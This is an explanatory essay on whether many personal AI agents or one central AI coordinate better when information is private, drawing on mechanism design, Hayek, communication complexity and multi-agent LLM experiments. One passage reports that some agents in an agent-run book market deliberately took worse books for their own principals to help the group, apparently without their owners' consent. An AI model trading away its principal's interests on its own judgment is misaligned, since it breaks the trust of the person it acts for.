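# Many personal AI agents or one central AI: coordination when information is private

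## The two arrangements and what separates them

A personal AI agent is a program that acts for one person or organisation. It reads their messages and calendar, and books, buys and sometimes negotiates on their behalf. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, contrasts a chatbot, which drafts an email, with an agent, which looks up the relevant information, writes the email and sends it. Once many people have such agents, the agents start to deal with one another over a price, a free afternoon or a shared budget. People could instead use a single AI that takes everyone's requests and decides for all of them. Both arrangements have to produce joint decisions when each party knows things that the others do not. Economists and computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed.

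### One trade, three ways

Ana has a bicycle to sell. It is worth 40 to her, so she would rather keep it than take less. Ben would pay up to 60. Neither knows the other's limit. If the bicycle changes hands at some price p between 40 and 60, Ana gains p − 40 and Ben gains 60 − p, and the two gains add up to 20 whatever p is. If they fail to agree, they lose that 20.

Ana and Ben are *principals*, the people for whom an agent acts. Her 40 and his 60 are *private information*, facts that one party knows and the others don't. The *full-information optimum* is the best joint outcome that a planner who knew everything could choose. Here it is a sale, worth 20, but if the bicycle were worth 65 to Ana, it would be no sale. A negotiation that ends without a deal is therefore not necessarily a failure, and an onlooker who doesn't know the two numbers can't tell whether a possible gain was missed.

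Suppose first that an *all-knowing AI*, an idealised system that has everyone's private facts without having to ask for them, handles the sale. It has both values, 40 and 60, so it gives the bicycle to Ben. These facts don't settle how to split the gain, because a sale at 41 and a sale at 59 yield the same total. To choose a price, the AI also needs an *objective*, the result its decisions aim for. "Make the total gain as large as possible" doesn't settle the price, but "make the total gain as large as possible and divide it equally" sets it at 50.

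A *central AI* also decides for both of them, but it has only the information that it observes or that people give it, so it has to ask. Suppose the sale goes ahead if Ben's stated number is at least as high as Ana's, at the price midway between the two. Economists call this a *mechanism*, a set of rules that turns what the parties report into a decision and payments. If both answer honestly, the price is 50 and each gains 10. But if Ana states 55 while Ben is honest, the price rises to 57.50 and her gain to 17.50. Similarly, if Ben states 45 while Ana honestly states 40, he gets the bicycle for 42.50. Stating false wishes or facts to get a better outcome is called *misreporting*. If both of them misreport in this way, Ana's 55 is higher than Ben's 45, so the AI calls off a sale that would have gained them 20 in total.

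More computing power would not have helped, because the AI calculated correctly from wrong numbers. Better rules can weaken the temptation to misreport, within limits that economic theory has established. The AI could also ask less and observe more. If it can read Ben's messages, it may find that he told a friend he would go to 60. That brings it closer to the all-knowing ideal, but it does so using information that Ben never chose to share with it.

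In the remaining case, Ana and Ben each have a *personal agent*, an AI agent that acts for one principal and holds that principal's private data. Ana's agent knows her lowest price is 40 and tries to get her a good price, while Ben's agent knows his highest price is 60 and tries to save him money. Ana's agent opens at 70, Ben's opens at 35, and they move closer in steps. They may settle at 52, or they may break off because each has to guess how far the other will go and has a reason to look less flexible than it is. This can happen without either agent lying, since both can simply withhold their limits. Bargaining also inevitably reveals some private information. When Ben's agent raises its offer from 35 to 50, Ana's agent learns that Ben can pay at least 50.

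The all-knowing AI is a useful benchmark for both real arrangements and shouldn't count as evidence for either, because nobody can install it. It collects the 20 every time, while the haggling agents sometimes collect nothing, but this doesn't show that one AI is better than two. The central AI that Ana and Ben could actually use has to ask them for information, and its answers are only as good as theirs.

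The bicycle example leaves out that Ana's own agent first has to get the 40 from Ana. An experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests how much information can be lost at that step. Employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, each brought in a book to give away, talked with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read, and then sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. They also ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could check how well each agent had learned its person's tastes. Agent and person agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and perhaps it is. But the market fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about their own people, and much less because of how they traded. Nobody had a motive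 to mislead their own agent; five minutes was too short to convey their tastes. A central AI would have to hold the same conversation with everybody.

### Information, goals and authority

"One AI" and "many agents" are loose descriptions, because moving from one to the other usually changes several things at once: where the information is kept, whose goals the AI pursues, and who may decide. Each of these can change without the others, and when an arrangement does well or badly, it matters which of them was responsible.

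Agents can share a goal and still hold different information. A bicycle shop might run two agents, one with the stock records and one with the customers' emails, both working for the shop's profit. Neither has anything to gain by misreporting, but the stock agent still has to work out which of its thousands of entries the other one needs.

An experiment can also change how information is distributed while keeping the goals the same. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways of serving many users. In one, a single agent, the *coordinator*, receives every user's request in one context (the text that a model has in front of it). In the other, a *peer-to-peer team* has one agent per user, and the agents can message each other. One of the test environments is a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients call during the morning, and to fit one in, an agent has to rebook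 someone who has a routine appointment. In twelve scenarios, each patient gives all the facts about the urgency in a single call. In twelve others, the facts arrive over two to five calls, and a relative may supply some of them. The patients' needs and the agents' tools are the same in both versions.

People can have the same information and still have different goals. If Ana and Ben reveal both numbers, Ana still wants 59 and Ben still wants to pay 41. A personal agent, however, doesn't always pursue only its principal's goal. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, says that some of the more cooperative agents in the book market deliberately accepted books lower on their own person's list so that every agent would have a book to take home. These agents belonged to individuals but behaved, in part, as if they served the group. It is unclear whether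 their owners would have agreed to that. Anthropic later re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, which can change an agent's goals while the books and readers stay the same.

Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook, because changing it doesn't change what an agent knows or whom it serves. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier market in employees' belongings, the agents made offers and closed deals with no human intervention once trading had begun. In *没有App、14个人、免费用*, the business reporters 林 and 郑 describe an assistant that Tencent is testing in its Chinese messaging service, WeChat. It can talk to a friend's assistant, draft messages, pass on replies and arrange plans, but the user has to confirm every step. The reporters also describe Cue, a personal agent from the company Manus, which can make payments by itself within a budget the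 user has set. Each of these agents acts for one person, but they differ in which actions need that person's approval. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is weighing how often a negotiating agent should check back with its user, and has looked at having users provide a signed document that confirms the task and the rules the agent must follow.

Agents can also have authority over one another. In another environment from Paliskara and colleagues, researchers' agents share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to meter their models, and the budget is too small for all the jobs. The experimenters added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead can change jobs, and in another it can only give advice. Each researcher keeps a separate agent throughout. Comparing these two versions is the cleanest test of authority here. Teams with and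 without a lead also differ in their goals, because only the lead is instructed to get the most value out of the whole budget.

In the most common mixed case at present, a single *provider* (the company that supplies the model or runs the service) operates everybody's separate agents. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, describes how this separation probably works in practice. A product that handles its users' email keeps a copy of the messages in a database, and a line of code outside the agent's control restricts each search to one user's rows. Two users' agents therefore differ in what they can read and whom they serve, but the same company may store both users' data, and it writes the rules for both agents.

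### Personal agents in the autumn of 2026

The agents that people use today mostly deal with businesses that have no agent of their own, which Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, calls a lopsided agent economy. For example, a traveller's agent may know that she would leave a day early for a nonstop flight, but it sees only the airline's published fares and can't get a counter-offer. Instinct, a personal agent from a San Francisco company of the same name, rings restaurants and other businesses on its own phone. Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, notes that since 2 August European Union rules have required such systems to say that they are not human. 龙, in *用户日增速10%*, reports a claim by Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, that 40% of users have shared a credit card with it within three weeks of joining.

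Agents do deal with other agents, chiefly among friends and family. In mid-September Instinct opened its Trusted Person Network to all its users, so that one person's agent can plan and share files directly with a friend's. 林 and 郑 give Shinn's count of more than 300,000 coordinations since then, from a user base that an outside report put at just over 100,000. The count is the founder's own, and sharing files is much simpler than negotiating. The network also works only between Instinct users, so the same company runs both sides of every conversation. That may change, as more than 150 organisations have joined A2A, a standard that lets agents built on different platforms find one another, communicate and trade without sharing their internal memory. Google started A2A in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it.

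Even friendly exchanges raise the question of what an agent should disclose. Hylak quotes a user who had his Instinct ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. In Hylak's own example, a roommate's agent asks whether he has recently bought dish soap. It should get an answer, but it should not be able to find out the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought, even though both answers come from the same list of orders.

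So far, agents whose principals want opposite things bargain mainly in experiments. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, suggests that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may soon haggle over a second-hand bicycle. Hiring is perhaps the closest to this kind of bargaining. The job site Indeed offers one agent that applies for jobs on a candidate's behalf and another that looks for candidates on an employer's, though it temporarily paused fully automatic applications after feedback from employers. Choudary points out that a candidate might not reveal that they would take a lower title in return for a wider role, and an employer might not reveal that it would raise the salary for someone exceptional. Anthropic has been asking law firms how their lawyers negotiate for clients. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as staying loyal to the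 client without disregarding the other party.

Google DeepMind researchers anticipated this a year earlier in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts possible economies of agents by whether they arise spontaneously or by design, and by how freely they connect with the ordinary human economy. The researchers expected a spontaneous, freely connected economy if nobody intervened. Instinct's network does not quite fit, since one company designed it and keeps it closed to other companies' agents, but it is connected to the human economy because the people on it use real credit cards.

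### Five matters to compare

The choice between personal agents and a central AI depends on five things, all of which affect Ana and Ben. The first is gathering knowledge, which is harder if Ana does not know her own number until somebody makes her an offer. The second is coordination, which can fail even without a conflict, as when Ana's agent promises the bicycle to Ben while her husband's agent promises it to a neighbour. The third is bargaining, which decides how the 20 is split and how often it is lost. The fourth is *leakage*, which happens when others learn more private information than the task requires, from words or by inference. Ana needs to know that Ben will pay 52, but not what is in his bank account. The fifth is power, which covers who writes the rules for selling the bicycle, who can change them, and where else Ana can take her bicycle if she does not like them.

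## Whether one AI could gather what everyone knows

Ana can tell a central AI in one sentence that her bicycle is worth 40 to her. An economy contains an enormous number of such facts, and economists have argued for a century over whether a single decision-maker could gather them all. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) framed the dispute as a choice between two transfers of knowledge. Either a central authority must obtain all the relevant knowledge that individuals have, or each individual must obtain the little extra they need to fit their plans to everyone else's. Whether one central AI works better than many personal agents depends mainly on whether the first transfer is more likely to succeed than the second.

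### The calculation debate

The debate began with an argument about prices in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920). Mises considered a state that owns all the means of production, such as mines, machines and half-finished goods. People in this state can still swap cigars for cigarettes, so consumer goods can have prices, but a mine has no price because nobody buys or sells mines. Mises thought the state could easily decide what it wanted, for instance a thousand hectolitres of wine rather than five hundred of oil, but would have trouble choosing how to produce it, say between using a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine. Each option uses up many intermediate goods over many years. Without prices, the planners have no common unit in which to add up the costs, and more facts about the river or the coal would not give them one.

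The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could produce the missing prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. The board announces a price for every input. The managers of state enterprises produce as cheaply as they can, and expand until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of any input that runs short and lowers the price of any that is in surplus. Abba Lerner took Lange's side. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarizes both as arguing that a planner with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently.

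Lange's board only needs to see shortages and surpluses, and never has to learn the managers' reasons. Hayek's 1940 reply therefore turned to motives. According to Kochanowicz, he asked what would make the managers follow the rule and what would stop them from cheating. Checking on them would take an army of controllers, who would have to work out what each manager could have done instead.

Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*), and he thought a computer could solve an economy's equations in less than half a second. Even if it could, someone would have to supply the data, and Hayek had already objected that these data are never "given" to a single mind. He accepted that a mind with all the information might conceivably reach the solution that prices bring about. Starting with an all-knowing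 AI assumes that such a mind exists, which in Hayek's phrase is "to assume the problem away".

### What Hayek claimed about knowledge

Hayek's essay makes several claims, and AI does not affect them all equally. One is that useful knowledge is local. A shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and somebody else knows of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies. Such people can use their knowledge only if they make the decision themselves or actively cooperate in it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the same examples and argue that Walmart's headquarters, with sales data from every till, may now know more about such matters than a shopkeeper does. They have a point, at least for facts that businesses routinely record.

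Hayek's 1945 essay does not use the word *tacit*, although readers often credit him with the claim that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to put it into words. He argued there that local knowledge cannot enter into statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. An AI that reads the individual records doesn't have to do this, so the objection is now much weaker.

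Tacit knowledge, which people can't put into words, is harder to gather. Cosmos Institute, drawing on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but couldn't list the signs, so a questionnaire wouldn't capture what she knows. A model trained on recordings of many such meetings might learn to react to the same signs. Cosmos Institute concedes that self-driving cars have learned to drive, a skill that Polanyi thought no schooling in theory could replace. But someone must first record the meetings and decide what to keep, and the data may leave out a handshake or a pause.

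Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. A planner with a complete record of yesterday would not know about a supplier that failed today. Live data shortens the delay in finding out, and how much the remaining delay matters depends on how long the decision can wait.

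Hayek's last claim is that prices solve much of the problem of getting knowledge to individuals. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, its price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know which of the two happened. He admired how little each participant has to know to do roughly the right thing. But prices cover only what people trade. Mises himself remarked that a calculation in money leaves out the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil. Much of what personal agents will have to settle, such as which of two colleagues gets Friday afternoon off, has no price either.

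### How much would have to be sent

Later economists measured how much knowledge people would have to communicate, which Hayek had not done. Suppose Ana and Ben share a garage and want to divide the 20 things in it. The value of one thing can depend on the others. For example, a bicycle pump is worth little to whoever doesn't get the bicycle, and a second ladder is worth less than the first. To state her wishes fully, Ana would therefore have to give a value for every possible bundle. Each item is either in a bundle or out of it, so there are 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,575 without the empty one. With 30 items, there are more than a billion.

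In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) considered a billion numbers too many for any human or machine. A phone can now store that many, though Ana still couldn't come up with them. With 50 items, there would be more than a quadrillion numbers, too many for the phone as well.

The task may not require people to state their preferences in full. Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, studied economies with *convex* preferences, which means roughly that people like a mixture of goods at least as much as the extremes. If someone announces a proposed allocation and a price for each good, everybody can check privately whether they could do better at those prices. If nobody could, the allocation is efficient, meaning no one can gain without someone else losing. As Segal (2006) recounts, this research showed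 that market prices confirm efficiency with the fewest numbers of any method that meets a technical condition of continuity. That supports Hayek's view of prices, although confirming that an allocation is efficient is easier than finding an efficient one.

The garage is not a convex economy, because items such as the ladder can't be divided. For such cases, Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if everybody is truthful. Suppose, for example, that Ana and Ben have established in conversation that Ben should have the single bicycle. They need not have revealed that they value it at 40 and 60, but they must have ruled out every case in which Ana values it more than Ben does. So the most Ana could value it, given what she has said, is no more than the least Ben could value it, given what he has said. Both would accept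 a sale at any price between those two values.

With 20 items, the procedure may need a price for every bundle, and Ana's prices may differ from Ben's. In the worst cases, every possible division is equally good. Any choice would then be right, but nobody can know this without knowing the values of the bundles, and the only prices that work are those values. The procedure must therefore be able to convey 1,048,575 numbers, as many as one person would need to state their wishes in full.

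The difficulty remains even if Ana and Ben settle for less than the best division. If they give everything in the garage to whichever of them values it more, they get at least half the total value of the best division. To guarantee any more than half, they may have to exchange at least 184,756 bits for 20 items and about 126 trillion for 50.

These limits apply to every procedure, whether a central AI questions Ana and Ben or their personal agents talk directly. Only the all-knowing AI escapes them. With two parties, a method without a centre comes close to the minimum if Ana's agent sends all her values to Ben's agent, which picks the best division. Ordinary markets don't avoid the limits, because in the hard cases no set of prices with one price per item, the same for everybody, will support the best division.

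Dividing the items is much easier when people's preferences have a known structure. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never makes anybody want less of another, then 20 prices are enough, and Nisan and Segal give a fast way to find them. If each further item adds less value the more a person already has, Ana and Ben can go through the garage item by item and give each thing to whoever reports the larger added value. This takes only 40 numbers and guarantees at least half the best total. An AI could learn such structure in advance. If it knew from thousands of other people that pumps go with bicycles, it could guess most of Ana's million values and ask her about the rest. Her personal agent could do this as well as a central AI, and both would guess wrong where her tastes are unusual.

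### A model of headquarters and local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI strengthens the case for centralisation. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The parties first agree on who will own the shops and ovens. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which gives each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her café could earn something without headquarters, which raises her share of the proceeds and so gives her more reason to invest effort.

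Two numbers describe the technology. The coordination gain λ is the factor by which the return on a manager's effort rises when both cafés are under joint direction. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is how much of the return she would earn together with headquarters she could still earn alone. Proposition 1 leaves private knowledge aside and states that central ownership creates more value if

λ > 1 + 3α.

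The condition follows from the Shapley weights. In a third of the possible orders the manager joins last, and the complete group is worth the same whoever owns the shops. In a sixth she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the remaining half she joins before headquarters does. If the return on her effort with headquarters and her own café is 1, these last two cases give her λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to invest when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest if it owns the shops, so with α = 0.2, central ownership is better if λ exceeds 1.6.

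Proposition 2 adds the assumption that some knowledge cannot be transferred. Each café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which only she can hold. Headquarters then gains no bargaining strength from owning the cafés, because the second café is worth nothing in a deal with the first manager. Under central ownership, the managers lose their fallback and learn less about their customers, so local ownership always does better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. In their account, AI weakens the argument by turning what the manager knows into records that headquarters can own along with the café. The condition from Proposition 1 then applies again.

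Proposition 3 deals with limited attention. There are now N similar managers, and headquarters can process at most K of their shops. Central ownership creates more value if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers and α = 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 when headquarters can process five shops (K = 5) and about 1.24 when it can process all ten. A coordination gain of 50 per cent would easily pass the second threshold but fall far short of the first. Part of this difference comes from the equations' severe assumption that, in a manager's dealings with headquarters alone, a shop that headquarters has not processed has no value. If the shop kept its ordinary value, the threshold at K = 5 would be about 1.49.

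Each of these conditions is sufficient but not necessary, so failing the test for one form of ownership does not show that the other is better. With two managers, α = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, for example, the test for central ownership fails. The managers would invest less under central ownership, but headquarters would invest more, and central ownership is still better if headquarters' effort matters enough.

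Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies as early evidence. In the 1980s, a system at its headquarters sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing has grown from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. The cookie chain illustrates the mechanism well, but the retail figures are weaker support because most of that growth came before today's AI, and big chains have advantages besides information.

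### Objections to the model

The model treats knowledge like a physical asset, such as an oven, that either stays with the manager or transfers whole to headquarters. Managers never report what they know, so they cannot lie about it. A real café manager would lose bargaining power by handing over her knowledge, so she has a reason to leave things out. The propositions do not address this problem of misreporting.

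The harm from central control in the model also differs from the harm Hayek described. His planners make bad decisions because the facts never reach them. In Proposition 2, all the parties work together in the end and use everything the managers know, whoever owns the shops. Central control loses value only because managers without a fallback have less incentive to learn, so they put less effort into it. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, likewise doubts that the model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

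Goldfarb's main objection is that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, a manual already sets out many of the local decisions, while the head office holds the know-how in marketing and supply. If AI makes that know-how available to everyone, a café owner can forecast demand and manage stock without a head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone. Goldfarb's argument suggests that AI may let managers do more alone. In the model, this means a higher α, and raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the threshold with two managers from 1.6 to 2.5. A personal agent that gives its principal the analytical skill of a large firm would have this effect.

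Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list counterforces of their own. One is latency, the time that signals take to travel. Trading firms place their algorithms close to the exchange, and a rover on Mars has to act alone because an answer from Earth takes minutes. A central AI could run a copy of itself on the rover, but a copy that acts before it reports back is deciding on local knowledge, much like Hayek's "man on the spot". Another counterforce is rare cases, such as unusual personal tastes, for which there is little data to learn from. Privacy rules may also forbid pooling the data, and licensing rules may require a human pilot or physician. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That seems plausible for latency and rare cases, but legislators can keep the legal rules in place however much AI improves.

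Hayek's defenders deny that the knowledge is there to be collected. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, written before the model appeared, separates information, which AI can gather, from contextual knowledge, which arises only when people act in a particular situation. Cosmos Institute makes a similar case against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig by name, using the Sony Walkman as its example. Sony's surveys consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and demand appeared once people could buy it. The AI company Thinking Machines also cites Hayek, warning that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence meets the same obstacle as central planning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026).

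The Walkman example is a stronger argument than the bank manager example, because better recording could not have captured a wish that people did not yet have. It doesn't prove that planning is impossible, and Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed this either. A central AI could launch trial products and watch what happens, but it would then be learning by experiment, with some failures, rather than calculating from data it already had. Personal agents have the same limit, since Ana's own agent cannot learn what the bicycle is worth to her before she does.

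## Agents that share a goal but not their information

When a café chain makes a poor decision, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from managers withholding what they know and how much from nobody having all the information. When everyone wants the same outcome, the damage can only come from the information being scattered. The bicycle shop's stock agent and email agent share a goal, but they can still make a bad decision together because each has only part of the information.

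Economists call a group that shares a goal but not its information a *team*. Marschak and Radner (1958) developed team theory in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* and later in a book. Taking what each member observes as given, they used the theory to find the decision rules that best serve the common goal, and to calculate what the team would gain if some member knew more. Pynadath and Tambe, in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, extended it to software agents and robots that act over many steps. By their definition, team members have no private goals. Few human organisations meet that standard. Theodore Groves, who studied incentives in teams, noted that employees far down a hierarchy may pursue objectives quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders know too little to monitor them. Agents that belong to one company come closer, since the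 company can give them all the same goal.

### A game with two coins

Suppose the shop's two agents each book a delivery van for the morning (0) or the afternoon (1). Each load is independently small (0) or large (1) with equal probability, and each agent knows only the size of its own load. Two large loads need separate trips. Any other pair fits in one van, so a second trip would be wasted. The team therefore wins if the agents book different times when both loads are large and the same time otherwise.

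One agent that sees both coins always wins. It answers 0 and 1 when both coins show 1, and 0 twice otherwise.

Now suppose that each agent sees only its own coin and the two can't communicate. They may agree on a plan beforehand, which fixes what each will answer on seeing 0 and on seeing 1. Call the first agent's answers a₀ and a₁ and the second agent's b₀ and b₁. To win every time, they would need

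a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The three equalities make all four answers the same, which contradicts the inequality. Every plan therefore fails for at least one of the four pairs of coins. Each pair comes up a quarter of the time, so no plan wins more than 75% of the time. Always answering 0 wins exactly 75% of the time. Of the sixteen possible plans, eight win 75% of the time and the other eight win 25%. Choosing a plan at random doesn't help, because the average of several plans can't beat the best of them.

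Sending a single bit brings the team's win rate back to 100%. The first agent sends its coin's value to the second and answers 0. The second answers 1 if both coins show 1, and 0 otherwise. If a win saves the shop 20, the bit raises the average saving from 15 to 20, so it is worth sending if it costs less than 5. The agents can halve the average message cost by agreeing that the first one writes only when its coin shows 1. The second agent then takes silence to mean 0, and the team still wins every time. Without that agreement, the second agent would learn nothing from silence.

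A central AI that has to ask for the coins does as well in this game as an all-knowing AI, apart from what it loses by asking, because neither agent has any reason to lie.

### Planning for agents that act apart

Most tasks take many steps, and what an agent does now affects what it will see later. The usual model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In a *partially observable* process, the agent sees only clues to the state. In a *decentralised* one, several agents each get their own clues, and the next state and the shared reward depend on what all of them do. In a 2000 conference paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gave the example of two robots pushing a box. The robots could stop to compare what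 they see, but then they would spend less time pushing.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied how much harder planning becomes when agents have separate observations. The problem is to decide whether any plan reaches a given total reward in a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. Earlier work had shown that this is *P-complete* for one agent that sees the full state. That places it among the hardest problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent that sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but probably not in polynomial time. For two or more agents with separate observations, Bernstein and colleagues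 proved that it is NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. P and NEXP are provably different, so no method can solve all such planning problems in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take even longer than exponential time.

Planning for two agents is harder than planning for one because each agent's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on clues it hasn't seen. A single agent with partial sight can use everything it has seen to work out the probability of each possible state, then choose its best action from those probabilities. With two agents, a planner has to choose complete rules for both together, with an action for every history of clues each agent might see. If there are two possible clues and two actions at each step, an agent can reach 31 different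 histories in five steps. That allows about two billion rules for one agent and more than four quintillion pairs of rules for two.

The proof turns a puzzle about tiling a floor, where certain tiles may not lie next to each other, into a planning problem. The environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent one of them. Each agent names a tile for its square, and they incur a penalty if their answers could not belong to the same correctly tiled floor. Neither agent knows which square the other was shown, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on a tiling for the whole floor in advance. A floor a million squares wide has a trillion squares, but its width takes only seven digits to write down, so a planning problem with a short description can require solving a very large puzzle.

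In these results, one planner writes the rules for every agent in advance, so a central AI would face the same difficulty if its agents then had to act without communicating. The difficulty disappears only if the agents' observations are combined before anyone acts. Pynadath and Tambe proved that when messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly without errors, a team can do no better than to share every observation, because each agent can ignore what it doesn't need. Planning for the team is then PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single agent that observes only part of the state, and P-complete if the combined observations reveal the full state.

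If sending messages can carry a penalty, the general problem remains NEXP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* includes bandwidth, the work of composing messages and the risk of revealing information to competitors among the possible penalties. Personal agents face that last risk even where bandwidth is plentiful. But these complexity results concern the worst case, and many tasks are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein consider two rovers that have to meet but can't see each other. Planning is simpler if neither rover's movements affect the other's movements or observations, and the researchers found polynomial-time algorithms for some tasks of this kind.

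### Agreement without pooling

Agents that can't share all their information might instead exchange their conclusions, and stop when they agree. Economists have studied this for *Bayesian* agents, which start from probabilities and update them correctly on new evidence. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two honest Bayesians start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that they know it, and so on.) The agents can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates and revising them after each announcement.

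Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents can agree to within ε, with high probability, by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, up to a constant factor. For ε = 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred bits, however much evidence each agent holds. If the agents had to find the right answer rather than merely agree, they might have to exchange about as many bits as they hold.

Agents can reach agreement with so little communication because they may agree on a poor estimate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a simple example. Two agents each hold one random bit and want to know whether the bits differ. Each agent puts the chance at 1/2, so they agree before communicating, and exchanging estimates tells them nothing new. Yet the two bits together determine the answer, so either agent could let the other work it out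 by sending its bit instead of its estimate.

The two bits are *complements*, because each is useless alone but decisive with the other. Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement does imply accuracy when the agents' information consists of *substitutes*, meaning that one agent's evidence is worth less to somebody who already has the other's. This has to hold whatever the agents have revealed so far. Two weather forecasters with overlapping data might come close to meeting this condition. The stock agent and the email agent probably wouldn't, since a list of spare parts and a customer's complaint may mean little until somebody sees them together.

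Agreement on an action doesn't guarantee that the action is good, just as agreement on a probability doesn't guarantee that the probability is accurate. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies a version of Aumann's procedure in which agents announce the action they expect to be best. The value of the action they agree on can shrink exponentially as the amount of communication needed to solve the problem grows.

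### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have seen human groups fail in a similar way since the 1980s. In a *hidden-profile* task, the facts that everybody has favour a wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are spread across the members. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, a 2012 review of these studies found that groups discussed facts they all had much more than facts only one member had. They also chose correctly much less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

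Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one of them, four agents choose among three refuges. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The right answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. The private facts come in pairs, and an agent can infer little from one fact without the other, much like the two random bits.

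Across fifteen models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues had filtered most of the tasks, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. The figures therefore measure how well groups cope with misleading shared evidence, but are little guide to how often it arises in ordinary work. On three of the tasks, human groups also did poorly, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

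Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports the most recent results. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted, with 400 episodes per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the right option a majority in about 85% of episodes. The other models' groups did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than tossing one coin for the whole group. Mythos 5 groups pooled evidence better than the others, but they still fell short of a single agent with all the facts, which was right nearly 100% of the time.

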